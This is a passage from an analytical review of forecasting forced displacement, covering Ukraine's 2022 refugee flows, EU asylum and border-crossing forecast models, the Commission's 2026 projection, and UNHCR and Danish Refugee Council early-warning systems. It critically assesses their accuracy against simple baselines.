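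Combining the two estimates into one expected number gives a result of little use. Suppose an analyst in early February gave an invasion a 25% chance and expected 4 million people to flee if it came. The average is 1 million, which is far too high if there is no war and far too low if there is one. An interior ministry needs the 25% to decide whether preparing is worth the cost, and the 4 million to decide how many beds to plan for.

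The earlier war in eastern Ukraine was a misleading guide to how many people would flee the country in 2022. After eight years of fighting there, the government had registered 1.46 million displaced people inside Ukraine, while neighbouring states had 53,000 Ukrainian refugees and asylum-seekers. That is about 28 internally displaced people for each refugee or asylum-seeker, although the 53,000 excludes Ukrainians who had moved abroad on other permits, such as work permits. By April 2022 there were 7.7 million displaced people inside Ukraine and 5.2 million refugees, a ratio of 1.5 to one. A forecaster who knew the 7.7 million in advance and applied the old ratio would have expected about 280,000 refugees. The earlier war had mostly stayed in one region, but in 2022 Russia also attacked the capital and other large cities, so moving elsewhere in Ukraine offered less safety.

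Even after the invasion, how many people fled depended on how the war went. UNHCR and governments in the region discussed the possible fall of the port of Odessa, which would have sent many more people into Moldova and Romania. Odessa held, so nobody can score the forecasts that depended on its fall.

### How open borders affected speed and destination

Ukrainians could leave quickly because they already had a legal way into the EU. Since 2017, those with biometric passports had been allowed to visit most of the EU without a visa for up to 90 days. Neighbouring governments kept their borders open after the invasion. A Syrian in Turkey in 2015 usually had to pay smugglers for a dangerous sea crossing, while a family in western Ukraine could take a train or drive to Poland.

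On 4 March 2022 the EU activated its Temporary Protection Directive for the first time. It had drawn up this law after the Yugoslav wars to deal with sudden mass arrivals. People who had been living in Ukraine as citizens or under protection there were entitled to a residence permit, work, housing, medical care and schooling without having to claim asylum individually. The protection initially lasted a year, and governments could extend it. Every member state except Denmark took part.

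The rush began before the decision. According to UNHCR's timeline, a million people had left by 1 March, and the daily flow was lower in the weeks after the decision than in the week before it. Some people may have left because they knew they would be allowed to stay and work abroad. It is impossible to tell how many from daily totals, because the fighting was changing at the same time and many of the people most ready to leave had already gone.

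The decision could more plausibly have affected where people went. Unlike the Dublin rules, the directive obliged every participating state to offer protection, so Ukrainians could choose among these countries, and visa-free travel let them get there legally. In March, a survey by UNHCR and UNICEF at reception sites in eastern Poland found that most refugees stayed between 20 minutes and seven hours before travelling on. Of the 4.9 million people registered for protection across Europe by January 2023, about 63% were outside the four EU countries that border Ukraine. Many of them might have gone to Germany or the Czech Republic anyway, to join relatives or find work, so the 63% doesn't measure the decision's effect. In April, UNHCR's planners knew about the decision but still expected half of all refugees to stay in the region around Ukraine.

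### Forecasting from searches and tweets

Wycoff, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The digital trail of Ukraine's 2022 refugee exodus*, studied whether public data could have predicted the flow into three of Ukraine's neighbours: Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. Singh, Donato and colleagues, in *Forced Migration from Ukraine*, a set of slides by the same team, describe the model, which covers the first six months of the war:

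expected log y(t) = β × z(t) + d(t)

Here y(t) is the number of people leaving on day t, and d(t) adjusts for the day of the week. The term z(t) is an indicator averaged over several days, and β measures how strongly the flow follows it. The team built indicators from Google searches, newspapers, databases of conflict events and news coverage, and Ukrainian-language tweets. They looked for tweets with phrases about leaving, such as "taking train to", and for terms such as "rockets" and "food shortage".

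How far ahead such a model can forecast depends on both the delay between tweets and crossings and the period over which tweets are averaged. If it averages tweets over a week on either side of a day ten days before the crossings, the last tweets it needs appear only three days before the crossings. The team tested shifts of up to 20 days in either direction, so even the longest would have given less than three weeks' warning.

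Google searches were generally the best signal, mainly for explaining the flow in retrospect and for *nowcasting* (estimating today's flow before the official count arrives). After the first peak, the previous week's average flow was a reasonable forecast by itself. This is close to the no-change baseline, so the more elaborate data were most useful in the opening weeks.

Singh and colleagues compared the indicators by R², the share of the variation in the logged flow that the model accounts for. A reception office cannot work out from R² how many people the model would miss. On a log scale, forecasting 10,000 arrivals when 20,000 come is the same error as forecasting 100,000 when 200,000 come, but an office that planned on the forecast would be 10,000 beds short in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

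The model is also hard to use in the opening weeks of a crisis, because it requires β, which the team estimated from the flows of the crisis itself. On 27 February an analyst would have had only three days of data. Using a β from an earlier crisis is risky, because Barker and Bijak's procedure picked largely different predictors for Syria and Ukraine. The best predictors even changed during the Ukrainian crisis. At first they were the negative tone of news reports and newspaper coverage of health, and later they were the previous week's flow and searches about food shortages.

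Several of the same researchers have since examined almost 2 million social media posts about Ukraine, Sudan and Venezuela in *Understanding the role of sentiment and emotion for predicting forced displacement* (Marahrens, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Whether a post was positive, negative or neutral predicted movement more reliably than whether it expressed joy, anger or fear, according to Notre Dame News' *Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises*. Three crises provide limited evidence that the signal would work in a fourth.

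### What the planning figures did to preparedness

The planning figures helped UNHCR raise money. The first regional plan, for 4 million refugees over six months, required $551 million from donors. The April plan, for 8.3 million over ten months, required $1.85 billion. Donors eventually covered 89% of UNHCR's own share of the refugee plan, a high rate for the agency.

UNHCR made its first cash payments in Poland on 15 March, in Moldova on 25 March and in Romania on 4 April, when more than 4 million people had already left Ukraine. The agency found it harder to get staff than money. It began fast-track recruitment in mid-April, and the recruits took about two months to arrive. Volunteers, local organisations and local authorities met most of the early needs. Juillard and colleagues still judge the response timely, given how small UNHCR's presence had been. A more accurate forecast on 1 March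 would probably have changed little in the first three weeks, because the agency first had to set up offices, but acting in January on the risk of invasion could have changed much more.

UNHCR also built up large stocks of relief goods for scenarios such as the fall of Odessa. When it no longer needed them, it gave some away to empty the warehouses, including blankets and towels to refugees in hotels who already had them. The evaluators still think the stockpiling was reasonable at the time and endorse the agency's "no regrets" policy of acting early at the risk of doing too much.

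They are more critical of UNHCR's data. The agency had no tools for predicting refugee movements, and it often published its monitoring results as snapshots or running totals, which made changes hard to follow. Border guards gave UNHCR one useful warning on 9 November, when they reported that people displaced from eastern Ukraine were staying in hotels and hostels near the Polish border and planned to cross if the situation escalated. UNHCR prepared free transport for them.

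## Forecasting asylum applications and border crossings in the European Union

The surge of 2015 led EU institutions to build their own forecasting systems. One forecasts asylum applications four weeks ahead, and another forecasts irregular crossings a year ahead. EU law now also requires the European Commission to make a projection every year, which member states take into account when they decide how much help to give one another.

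### Asylum applications four weeks ahead

Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022), in *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*, describe a system that covers about 200 countries of origin and 30 European destinations. They developed it at the University of Catania, the EU's asylum agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They argue that the causes of migration differ too much between countries, and change too quickly, for a single model to cover them all. The system therefore fits a separate model to each pair of origin and destination countries, such as Syria and Germany, and refits it every week.

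The system uses data on countries of origin, the EU's border and destination countries. For countries of origin, it draws on GDELT, a database of events reported in news worldwide. Carammia and colleagues kept 240 of GDELT's 316 event types and gave each a weight, positive if it was likely to make people leave and negative if it was likely to reduce migration. The weighted counts form five weekly indices covering politics, social unrest, conflict, the economy and governance. The system also uses Google searches on 17 topics, including passports, the right of asylum and particular destinations. For the EU's border, it uses Frontex's counts of irregular crossings. For destination countries, it uses recognition rates, the share of asylum decisions that grant protection, since people may avoid a country that rejects most applicants.

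Each week the system goes through four steps:

1. It tests every series for a change point in its average or variability. It also raises an alert if the average of the last six weeks is more than 1.1 times that of the last 24.
2. It estimates how far each series runs ahead of applications. Searches for "passport", for example, might rise six weeks before applications do.
3. It fits a model to the past year of data for that pair of countries.
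4. It forecasts the inputs for the next four weeks from their last 12 weeks, and puts those values into the model. For an input that leads by six weeks it can use real values, because they are already on record.

The third step has to choose among hundreds of inputs with only about 52 weekly observations. Ordinary regression would fail here, so Carammia and colleagues use an *elastic net*, a relative of the LASSO procedure that Barker and Bijak applied to Syria. It chooses the weight β on each input to minimise

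(1/N) × Σ(actual − fitted)² + λ × [½(1 − α) × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|]

The first part is the average squared error, and the second is a penalty for large weights. In the penalty, the sum of absolute weights pushes the weakest ones to zero, which removes those inputs. The sum of squares spreads the weight across inputs that move together instead of putting it arbitrarily on one of them. Carammia and colleagues set α at 0.5 to balance the two sums, and the system recalculates λ, the size of the penalty, each week.

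A test of the system simulated a forecast every week from April 2017 to September 2019, using only data available at the time. For applications by Syrians in Germany, the average error was 7% and the median was 4%. The benchmark was ARIMA, a standard time-series model that uses only past applications. Its average error was 15.2% and its median was 14.7%. The system also beat the benchmark for most of the 70 flows examined in detail.

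These results are good for ordinary weeks, but they should be discounted a little. The ARIMA model tends to pull its forecasts back towards the average of the series, so it can be easier to beat than the no-change baseline when a flow has settled at a new level. The errors may also be larger than they look. In an example for Afghan applicants, Carammia and colleagues report the benchmark's error with its sign, as −17.5%. If they also averaged signed errors for Syrians, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. They add that forecasts nearly always stayed within two standard errors of a moving average of actual applications, but this does not measure how often actual applications fell within the model's forecast range.

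The test starts too late to include 2015, so it can't show whether the system would have warned of that surge. It does show what happened after the EU–Turkey statement of March 2016, when detected crossings by Afghans fell from about 26,700 a month in the year before the statement to 1,430 in the year after. Asylum applications fell about six months later, from an average of 123,308 a month across Europe between October 2015 and September 2016 to 63,170 over the next twelve months. The forecasts for Syrians in Germany were worst at the start of the test, when the training year still included months from before this drop.

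Some delay is unavoidable with a moving window because, six months after a sudden change, half of the data in a one-year window still comes from before the change. With a shorter window, the model would adapt faster but have even fewer observations for choosing among the inputs. Carammia and colleagues say the model usually adapts "with a short delay" and sometimes predicts a sharp change in advance, as it did around June 2018 and June 2019.

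The inputs the model selected also changed. Until mid-2018, the best predictors of Syrian applications in Germany included Greece's recognition rate and searches in Syria about Egypt. Later they included searches about Lebanon and passports, and economic events in Turkey. Carammia and colleagues take this as a sign that the migration was changing. That may be right, but with so many inputs and so few weeks of data, some would enter and leave the model by chance.

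Four weeks is enough time to change staff rotas or open reserve beds, but not to build housing. Like Germany's May 2015 forecast, the system also misses people who have arrived but not yet applied for asylum.

### Irregular crossings a year ahead

Budgeting requires forecasts over a longer horizon. A Joint Research Centre team first tried to forecast crossings of the central Mediterranean six months ahead from data alone, including food prices, inflation and past crossings. Crossings are harder to extrapolate than asylum applications. The correlation between crossings and their level six months earlier was only 0.35, compared with 0.75 for asylum applications in Italy. The model missed the surge at the start of the Arab Spring, when monthly crossings rose from a few hundred in 2010 to about 6,000 in February 2011. It also forecast the 2023 departures from Tunisia poorly. Both surges had political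 causes that none of the model's inputs measured.

The team then added human judgement. Bosco, Minora and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts*, forecast the total number of crossings over twelve months on each of five routes. They use a neural network, a flexible statistical model that learns a relationship from examples. Its inputs are the year, the month and a rating of how unstable the route will be. In past data, the rating depends on the month's crossings x and on s, the standard deviation of crossings in that calendar month across the years:

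- 0 ("stable") if x is below s
- 0.5 ("moderately unstable") if x is from s up to 2s
- 1 ("unstable") if x is 2s or more

For future months, analysts set the rating after considering conflicts, smuggling, border controls and conditions in countries of origin and transit. They may choose values in between, such as 0.2.

Despite labels such as "unstable", the rating measures the size of the flow. If s for July is 5,000, rating next July as 1 means predicting that at least 10,000 people will cross. A route with 12,000 crossings every July would still be labelled "unstable". The calendar inputs supply only the season and the passage of time, so most of the new information about the coming year has to come from the analyst.

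To produce a range, Bosco and colleagues keep the 100 best networks and discard their most extreme monthly outputs. They assemble 10,000 artificial years by drawing at random from the remaining values for each month, and use the lowest and highest annual totals as the ends of the range. This range reflects how much the networks disagree with one another, given the rating. It doesn't allow for the chance that the analyst is wrong, and it has no stated probability, so its coverage can't be judged against a target.

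### Testing the one-year forecast

Bosco and colleagues tested the method on 32 twelve-month periods, from February 2021–January 2022 to September 2023–August 2024. They had no record of analysts' ratings, so they computed ratings from the actual crossings. In the main test, they averaged the true monthly ratings over each half-year. In a second, they rounded those averages to 0, 0.5 or 1, and in a third, they used the exact rating for every month.

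| Route | In range, averaged ratings | In range, rounded ratings | In range, exact ratings | Reported average error | Average error when outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 89 | 1,400 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 2,213 | 7,100 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 189 | 1,500 |
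| Western Balkan | 19 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 4,936 | 12,200 |
| West African | 20 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 1,570 | 4,200 |

The two error columns refer to the main test, and the last is calculated from the reported averages. Bosco and colleagues describe the errors as generally very low, but they count any outcome inside the forecast range as an error of zero and measure outcomes outside it from the nearest end. If the range is 80,000 to 120,000 and 125,000 people cross, the error is 5,000, although the middle of the range is off by 25,000. Leaving out the zeros raises the average error on the Western Balkan route from about 5,000 to about 12,000, still measured from the nearest end of the range.

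A more serious problem is that the ratings were based on the actual outcomes. To give the same ratings in January 2021, an analyst would have had to know roughly how large the flow would be in each half of the coming year. Averaging makes the ratings less precise but never badly wrong. None of the tests covers the most important error, in which an analyst expects a quiet year and a surge follows. The results therefore show how the model performs when expert judgement is largely correct.

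Even small changes to the averaged ratings could matter. Rounding them cut the number of Western Balkan periods inside the range from 19 to ten and more than doubled the average error. It made little difference on the central Mediterranean and West African routes, and improved the eastern Mediterranean result. Bosco and colleagues call the model robust to moderate changes in the rating, except on the Western Balkan route. But they designed the rating so that analysts would choose from three simple levels, so rounded ratings are probably closer to real use than averages with decimals. Even exact ratings put only 18 Western Balkan periods inside the range, so better analysts would not have fixed the remaining misses.

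The 32 twelve-month periods also provide less evidence than 32 independent periods would. Each shares eleven months with the next, so a single unusual month can affect twelve results. The 43 months of test data contain only three separate full years.

The official task is also harder because Frontex's figures appear two to three months late, whereas each test period began in the month after the training data ended. A projection made in mid-October for the next calendar year may be based on data only up to July, so it has to reach 17 months ahead. That is close to the furthest ahead that the OECD suggests forecasts can be useful.

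Bosco and colleagues do not report a no-change baseline. Another useful comparison would be the average of past months with the same rating and season. If that did as well as the neural network, nearly all of the network's accuracy would come from the analyst's rating. Using analysts is still reasonable, since the data-only model failed because it lacked political information. But the Joint Research Centre needs to score the analysts too, by keeping their ratings and comparing them with what happened.

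### When crossings exceed anything in the data

The West African route runs by sea to Spain's Canary Islands. From 2020, crossings on it rose to as much as a hundred times their earlier level. In most of the later test periods, the flow exceeded anything in the training data, and the model forecast too few people.

The highest normal rating, 1, covers every month above 2s, no matter how far above. If the worst month in the training data had 3,000 crossings, the network has no example of a 1 that meant 10,000, so its forecast for such a month will be too low even if the analyst correctly gives the highest rating.

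Bosco and colleagues suggest allowing ratings above 1 to represent a "new normal". When they raised the maximum to 1.2, the number of periods inside the range rose from 20 to 26. But they made this change knowing that the forecasts had been too low. An analyst in early 2023 would have had to foresee a record and also guess whether 1.1, 1.2 or 1.5 would produce the right number. Ratings above 1 don't correspond to fixed numbers of people, because the network is extrapolating beyond its examples. The adjustment is a reasonable way to explore a scenario, but this test does not show that analysts could have used it to forecast the surge.

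Forecasters can partly make up for this by watching for surges during the year. In *Quantitative early warning models for mixed migration towards the EU*, Pingsdorf, Minora and colleagues (2025) explain that a jump in asylum applications is certain evidence of a surge, but appears only after the surge has begun. More fighting in a distant country gives officials more time, but it may never lead anyone to Europe. Pingsdorf and colleagues tested two alarm methods on applications by Turkish and Egyptian nationals, including a version of the running total that Napierała and colleagues used. One method missed a few real changes, and the other caught more of them but gave more false alarms.

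### The Commission's projection for 2026

A 2024 law requires the Commission to report on migration every year and include a projection for the next year, with the expected number of arrivals by sea. The Commission uses the report when proposing the size of the Annual Solidarity Pool, through which member states help those under the most pressure by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or offering other support. If the projection is too low, the pool may be too small for the countries where people arrive.

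In November 2025 the European Commission published the first of these reports, *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*. The Commission expected irregular arrivals in 2026 to be lower than in 2024 on all the main routes, and asylum applications to keep falling. The projection builds on a Joint Research Centre method. The public report gives only the direction of change, and the numbers are in a separate document classified as "EU Restricted", the lowest of the EU's four levels of secrecy.

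The data for 2026 come mainly from Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%* (2026), which covers January to October. The applications figure comes from The Brussels Times' *EU asylum claims drop 17% as backlogs persist and recognition rates fall* (2026) and covers the first half of the year.

| | Projected for 2026 | Change from the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All irregular crossings | Lower than in 2024 | Down 29%, to almost 110,000 |
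| Central Mediterranean | Busiest route; stable or lower | Down 55%, to 26,600; second busiest |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Continued decline | Down 12%, to 38,200; busiest |
| Western Mediterranean | Stable or lower | Up 21% |
| West African | Stable or lower | Down 13% |
| Asylum applications | Continued decline | Down 17%, to about 332,000 |

The projection's overall direction was right. Its comparison year was 2024, and crossings "more than halved" over two years, according to the Commission's next report, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026). The EU's home affairs commissioner put the fall at 55%, as Duma reported in *Европейската комисия* (2026).

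This was an easy forecast to get right, though, because crossings were already well below their 2024 level when the Commission published it. A no-change forecast based on 2025 would also have pointed to a decline. Getting the direction right is weak evidence of accuracy anyway. If the classified figure was 10% below 2024, for example, an actual fall of 55% would mean that the projected number of crossings was twice the outcome.

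The Commission wrongly expected the central route to remain the busiest, although its first report had noted the growth of arrivals on the Greek island of Crete. Boats from Libya can head for Italy, on the central route, or for Crete, on the eastern one. In 2026 the passage to Crete was the busiest part of the eastern route. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reports that arrivals in Crete rose by 105% while crossings into Greece as a whole fell by 23%.

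The projection may also have been wrong about the western Mediterranean, where numbers increased compared with 2025. However, the projection was only that they would not exceed those of 2024.

The decline also shrank during the year, from 37% in the first half, according to Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 37%* (2026), to a third over the first nine months, according to its *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 1/3* (2026). In October alone, crossings were only 6% below the previous October, and on the West African route they were four times as high. The one-year model had failed most clearly on that route because of record flows, and flows there were again changing within weeks.

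The Commission published its second annual report on 6 November 2026 as COM(2026) 835, according to InfoEUROPA's *Informe europeo sobre asilo y migración 2026* (2026). Gaveas reports that the Commission expects departures from Libya to continue in 2027. It again found Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus to be under migratory pressure, as Euronews reported in *EU labels Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus 'under migratory pressure'* (2026). On 3 December, ministers reached a political agreement on the pool for 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026).

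### Secrecy and public scoring

The first report doesn't explain why the Commission classified the projection, but it says two companion documents are withheld because their data are so detailed that publishing them could hamper the work of the Commission and EU agencies. The same concern may apply to the projection, since smugglers could use a forecast for a particular month and stretch of coast to guess where patrols would be.

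Diplomacy and money may be further reasons for keeping forecasts from the public. Publishing a high forecast of departures from Tunisia or Libya could offend a government whose cooperation the EU wants. It would also invite lobbying, since countries that draw on the pool would benefit from a high forecast and those that pay into it from a low one. But member governments agree on the pool among themselves, so withholding the forecast from the public does little to stop them from arguing about it.

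The case for secrecy is much weaker for an annual range for a whole sea route. The Commission already tells the public which route it expects to be busiest and whether it expects traffic on each route to rise or fall. Smugglers would learn little more from the range, but without it outsiders cannot calculate the projection's error or coverage, or compare it with a no-change baseline.

Outside scrutiny is especially valuable here because the Commission is partly forecasting the results of its own policies, which gives it an incentive to expect success. It attributes the expected decline to agreements with other countries, stronger borders and action against smugglers, and it may be right about all three.

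Publishing the figures a year late would avoid most of the risks. By early 2027 the projection for 2026 will be of little use to smugglers, and Frontex will have a full year of crossings to compare it with. The Commission could release the analysts' ratings at the same time, so that researchers could see whether an error came from the model or from the analysts.

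## Early warning of displacement worldwide

The EU's systems count people when they reach Europe or apply for asylum there, but most people who flee move within their own country or to a neighbouring one, where aid agencies have to find them food and shelter. Two agencies have built systems that forecast displacement by country of origin. UNHCR's system gives monthly probabilities of a surge up to six months ahead, while the Danish Refugee Council's, called Foresight, forecasts the number of displaced people one to three years ahead.

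### From 95 variables to three probabilities

*An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes UNHCR's model, which covers refugees and asylum seekers leaving 219 countries but not people displaced inside them. The model forecasts the risk that a flow will pass a threshold, because exact numbers are hard to predict and the statistics are uncertain in a crisis. In an article for the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, the head of programme at the UN's emergency fund similarly concluded that models could identify countries at high risk of large displacement over one to three months but "could not produce accurate forecasts".

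The model puts each country in one of three classes each month:

- "sudden increase", if the flow is above the threshold and a change-point test finds an upward shift
- "steady high flow", if it is above the threshold without such a shift
- "low flow", if it is below the threshold

Henningsen converts annual thresholds of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 people to monthly amounts, so the lowest is about 167 people a month. The model is scored against UNHCR's nowcasts, which are partly modelled estimates of the flows.

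The calculation has four steps:

1. It collects 95 variables on each country, including deaths in conflict, food prices, national income, political stability, natural disasters and forecasts of conflict.
2. It compresses them into five components, each a weighted mixture of the 95, which together retain about 90% of the variation. Models using these five did better than models using every variable.
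3. It fits three models by gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each model compares two of the three classes.
4. It adjusts the three sets of results and combines them into one probability for each class.

Separate versions estimate the risk one, three and six months ahead. In December 2023, the three-month version would have combined December's economic data with a forecast of conflict in March 2024 to estimate the risk for March.

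The second step could lose a signal that appears only just before a surge, because it keeps whatever varies most in the data. That is probably the lasting difference between rich, stable countries and poor, unstable ones, which helps to identify countries with steady high flows.

### What the scores measure

Henningsen tested the model on March to June 2024. *Log loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

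| Threshold (people a year) | Log loss at 1, 3 and 6 months | Brier score at 1, 3 and 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.08 |

These numbers need a reference point. About 3% of cases were sudden increases, 33% steady high flows and 64% low flows. A forecaster who knew only these shares and stated them for every country would have a log loss of

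−(0.03 × ln 0.03 + 0.33 × ln 0.33 + 0.64 × ln 0.64) = 0.76

A forecaster that always forecasts the shares of the three classes would get a Brier score of 0.48 if the squared errors are summed across classes and 0.16 if they are averaged. Both definitions are in use. The model's six-month score at the lowest threshold is also 0.16, so if Henningsen averaged, the model did no better there than this simple forecaster.

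The paper doesn't state whether its Brier score of 0.16 is summed or averaged over the classes, but it must be a sum if the reported log loss is the standard one. A case in which the correct class had probability p adds −ln p to the log loss and at most 2(1 − p)² to the summed squared error, which is never more than about 0.81 times −ln p. With a log loss of 0.31, the Brier score can therefore be at most 0.25 if summed, or 0.08 if averaged, and the reported score is about twice the maximum for an average. The score should therefore be compared with 0.48, and the model's error is two thirds lower than that.

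So the model has skill, but the overall scores cannot show whether it has any at forecasting surges. A hypothetical forecaster who always gave a surge a 3% chance, and put the other 97% on the correct one of the two remaining classes whenever there was no surge, would have a log loss of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.06. Those scores are better than the model's at every threshold and horizon, yet this forecaster would have no idea when a surge was coming. Nobody could predict the other two classes that well, but most countries probably stay in the same class from month to month, and a model can score well by recognising them.

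An earlier, yearly version had this problem in practice. *Early Warning for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen and Del Panta, 2023), a work in progress, reported an accuracy of 88% for refugees and 82% for internally displaced people. But the models missed all seven sudden increases in refugee flows and all five in internal displacement during the test year. They predicted two increases of each kind, all in the wrong countries. The best predictor of refugee flows was the number of refugees a country had already produced, which helps little with a country that has produced few.

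The scores in the table improve as the threshold rises. Henningsen infers that larger crises leave clearer signals. That may be true, but higher thresholds also make good scores easier to get, because more countries fall into the low class. If the class shares at the 25,000 threshold were, hypothetically, 1%, 9% and 90%, a forecast that always used those shares as its probabilities would have a log loss of 0.36 instead of 0.76. Without the actual shares at each threshold, the improvement is not evidence of clearer signals.

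Henningsen examines sudden increases separately, comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often the increases occurred. At the lowest threshold and one month ahead, the average gap was 10 percentage points, which is large for an event that happens 3% of the time. Probabilities that were too low can explain at most 3 of those points, so at least 7 came from probabilities that were too high. The model must therefore have given sudden increases an average chance of about 7% or more. It overestimated the risk most when it stated probabilities of 30% to 50%, so an official who prepares whenever the stated risk passes 30% would prepare too often. The model could perform worse in real use, because Henningsen used the test data to help adjust the probabilities.

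The test is also short, covering only four months. With 219 countries, that gives 876 cases at each horizon. About 26 of these would be sudden increases at the lowest threshold, and presumably fewer at the higher ones. The only benchmark mentioned is a forecast that always picks the most common class. A no-change forecast would be much harder to beat, but the test doesn't include one.

UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026) divides 25 African countries into squares of half a degree, about 55 km across at the equator, and forecasts whether up to 10, 11 to 500, or more than 500 people will flee each square in a month. Fewer than 0.3% of cases fall in the class of more than 500 people. UNHCR scored the forecasts by the area under the precision–recall curve, which rises towards 1 as a model catches more events with fewer false alarms.

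| Months of more than 500 people fleeing | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR's combined model | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| No-change baseline | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

This is better evidence of skill on large events than anything in the 2025 paper, though the comparison favours the model. The measure rewards ranking squares by probability, which the model does, while a no-change forecast gives only a yes or no. On F1, which scores firm yes-or-no answers across all three classes, the two were almost level at three months, with 0.757 for the model and 0.756 for the no-change forecast. UNHCR concedes that its models "struggle with the large displacement situations". Most spikes last only one to three months, so a spike visible today will usually be over in six months, and a six-month forecast usually has to predict one that has not yet begun.

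The same document reports that Henningsen's model predicts sudden increases with more than 80% accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of all cases classified correctly, this is a poor result, because a model that never predicted an increase would be about 97% accurate.

### Foresight and the war in Sudan

Foresight forecasts the stock of displaced people from a country at the end of a year, counting refugees, asylum seekers and internally displaced people. The Danish Refugee Council developed it with IBM for 26 countries, which account for about 92% of the world's displaced people. Foresight uses 148 indicators of conflict, governance, the economy, the environment and society. The Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) explains that the system combines two gradient-boosted models and fits a separate version for each year ahead.

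The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* (2023) gives an average error of 19% over 188 forecasts, half of which were within 10% of the outcome. The number of displaced people usually changes slowly, so a forecast of no change might also have a small error. Of the report's 26 forecasts for the end of 2023, 20 were within 10% of the 2022 level. The council does not compare its 19% average error with that of a no-change forecast.

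Foresight's misses were in the countries where displacement jumped. For Ukraine in 2022, it forecast 0.94 million displaced people, but the council later estimated 13.8 million. It forecast 2.0 million for Myanmar, where the later estimate was 2.8 million, and 3.9 million for Somalia, where the later estimate was 4.7 million.

Sudan provides a cleaner test because the council published its forecast in March 2023, before war broke out on 15 April. Foresight predicted that the number of displaced Sudanese would rise from 4.70 million to 4.78 million by the end of 2023, an increase of less than 2%, and stay there in 2024. By the end of 2023, 9.1 million people were displaced by conflict within Sudan, allAfrica reported. The forecast was 47% below that figure, which excludes refugees abroad.

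Africa Center's *Conflicts Causing Record Level of Forced Displacement in Africa* (2024) gives mid-2024 totals, which makes it possible to add the missing baseline for the six African countries with the most displaced people. The forecasts were made in March 2023 for the end of 2024, and the no-change figures are the council's estimates for 2022. All numbers are in millions.

| Country | No change | Foresight | Counted, mid-2024 | No-change error | Foresight error |
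|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 4.70 | 4.78 | 12.66 | −63% | −62% |
| DR Congo | 6.60 | 7.07 | 8.02 | −18% | −12% |
| Somalia | 4.72 | 4.94 | 5.02 | −6% | −2% |
| Nigeria | 3.65 | 3.95 | 3.85 | −5% | +3% |
| Ethiopia | 5.04 | 5.41 | 3.54 | +42% | +53% |
| South Sudan | 4.53 | 4.75 | 3.37 | +34% | +41% |

Foresight was more accurate than assuming no change in four countries and less accurate in two, but its average error was 29%, against 28% for no change. Six countries are a small sample, the outcome figures date from half a year before the forecast date, and some of the fall in Ethiopia and South Sudan may reflect changes in how agencies counted. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that forecasting with 148 indicators was much more accurate than repeating last year's number.

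The council acknowledges that Foresight generally doesn't capture sudden surges, because it uses data only up to the previous year and learns from past trends. It can still help an agency plan for long crises, where a few percent either way affects budgets, and its forecasts for DR Congo, Somalia and Nigeria were useful for this. It is not an early-warning system for new wars, but the council's description of its accuracy as "high" encourages people to use it as one.

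Foresight's forecasts reflect a war once it is in the data. The 2024 report forecast that Sudan would be one of the main sources of further displacement, according to CSR.dk's *Displacement is going to increase by more than 6.8 million people*. The 2025 report attributed 2.1 million of a forecast global increase of 6.7 million to Sudan, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025).

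Reuters' *Danish Refugee Council warns 4 million more face displacement as aid drops* (2026) reports the council's latest forecast, that more than 4 million people will be "newly displaced" by the end of 2027. If the council still uses its 2023 method, this figure is the net increase in the number of displaced people. The forecast would then be correct if 7 million people fled and 3 million went home, but agencies would have had 7 million newly displaced people to help.

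Estimates made after the war in Sudan began were also too low. UN agencies drew up three scenarios, and in the worst, more than 3 million people would be newly displaced inside the country by October 2023. The number passed that level by early August and reached 4.9 million by November, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Displacement in Sudan worse than the worst case scenario* (2023).

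The fighting in Sudan had displaced 730,000 people internally in its first four weeks, or about 26,000 a day. At that rate, the total would have reached 3 million in the second week of August. The "worst case" assumed that displacement would slow down, but it continued without slowing. Extrapolating the early rate would have given a good forecast for Sudan, but the same method applied to Ukraine's first ten days would have predicted 27 million refugees within six months. For April 2024, the agencies widened their range for Sudan to between 3 and 10 million. The wider range reflected the uncertainty better, but it came without probabilities, so planners had to choose a number themselves.

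### Choosing what to predict in Somalia

Many of these differences in performance come from decisions made before anyone fits a model. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) sets out nine of them, drawing on work to forecast internal displacement in Somalia for UN Global Pulse, a UN data laboratory. Modellers must choose the unit of analysis, time horizon, target, input variables and treatment of missing data. They must also choose a type of model and decide how to select among candidates, measure performance and put the result to use.

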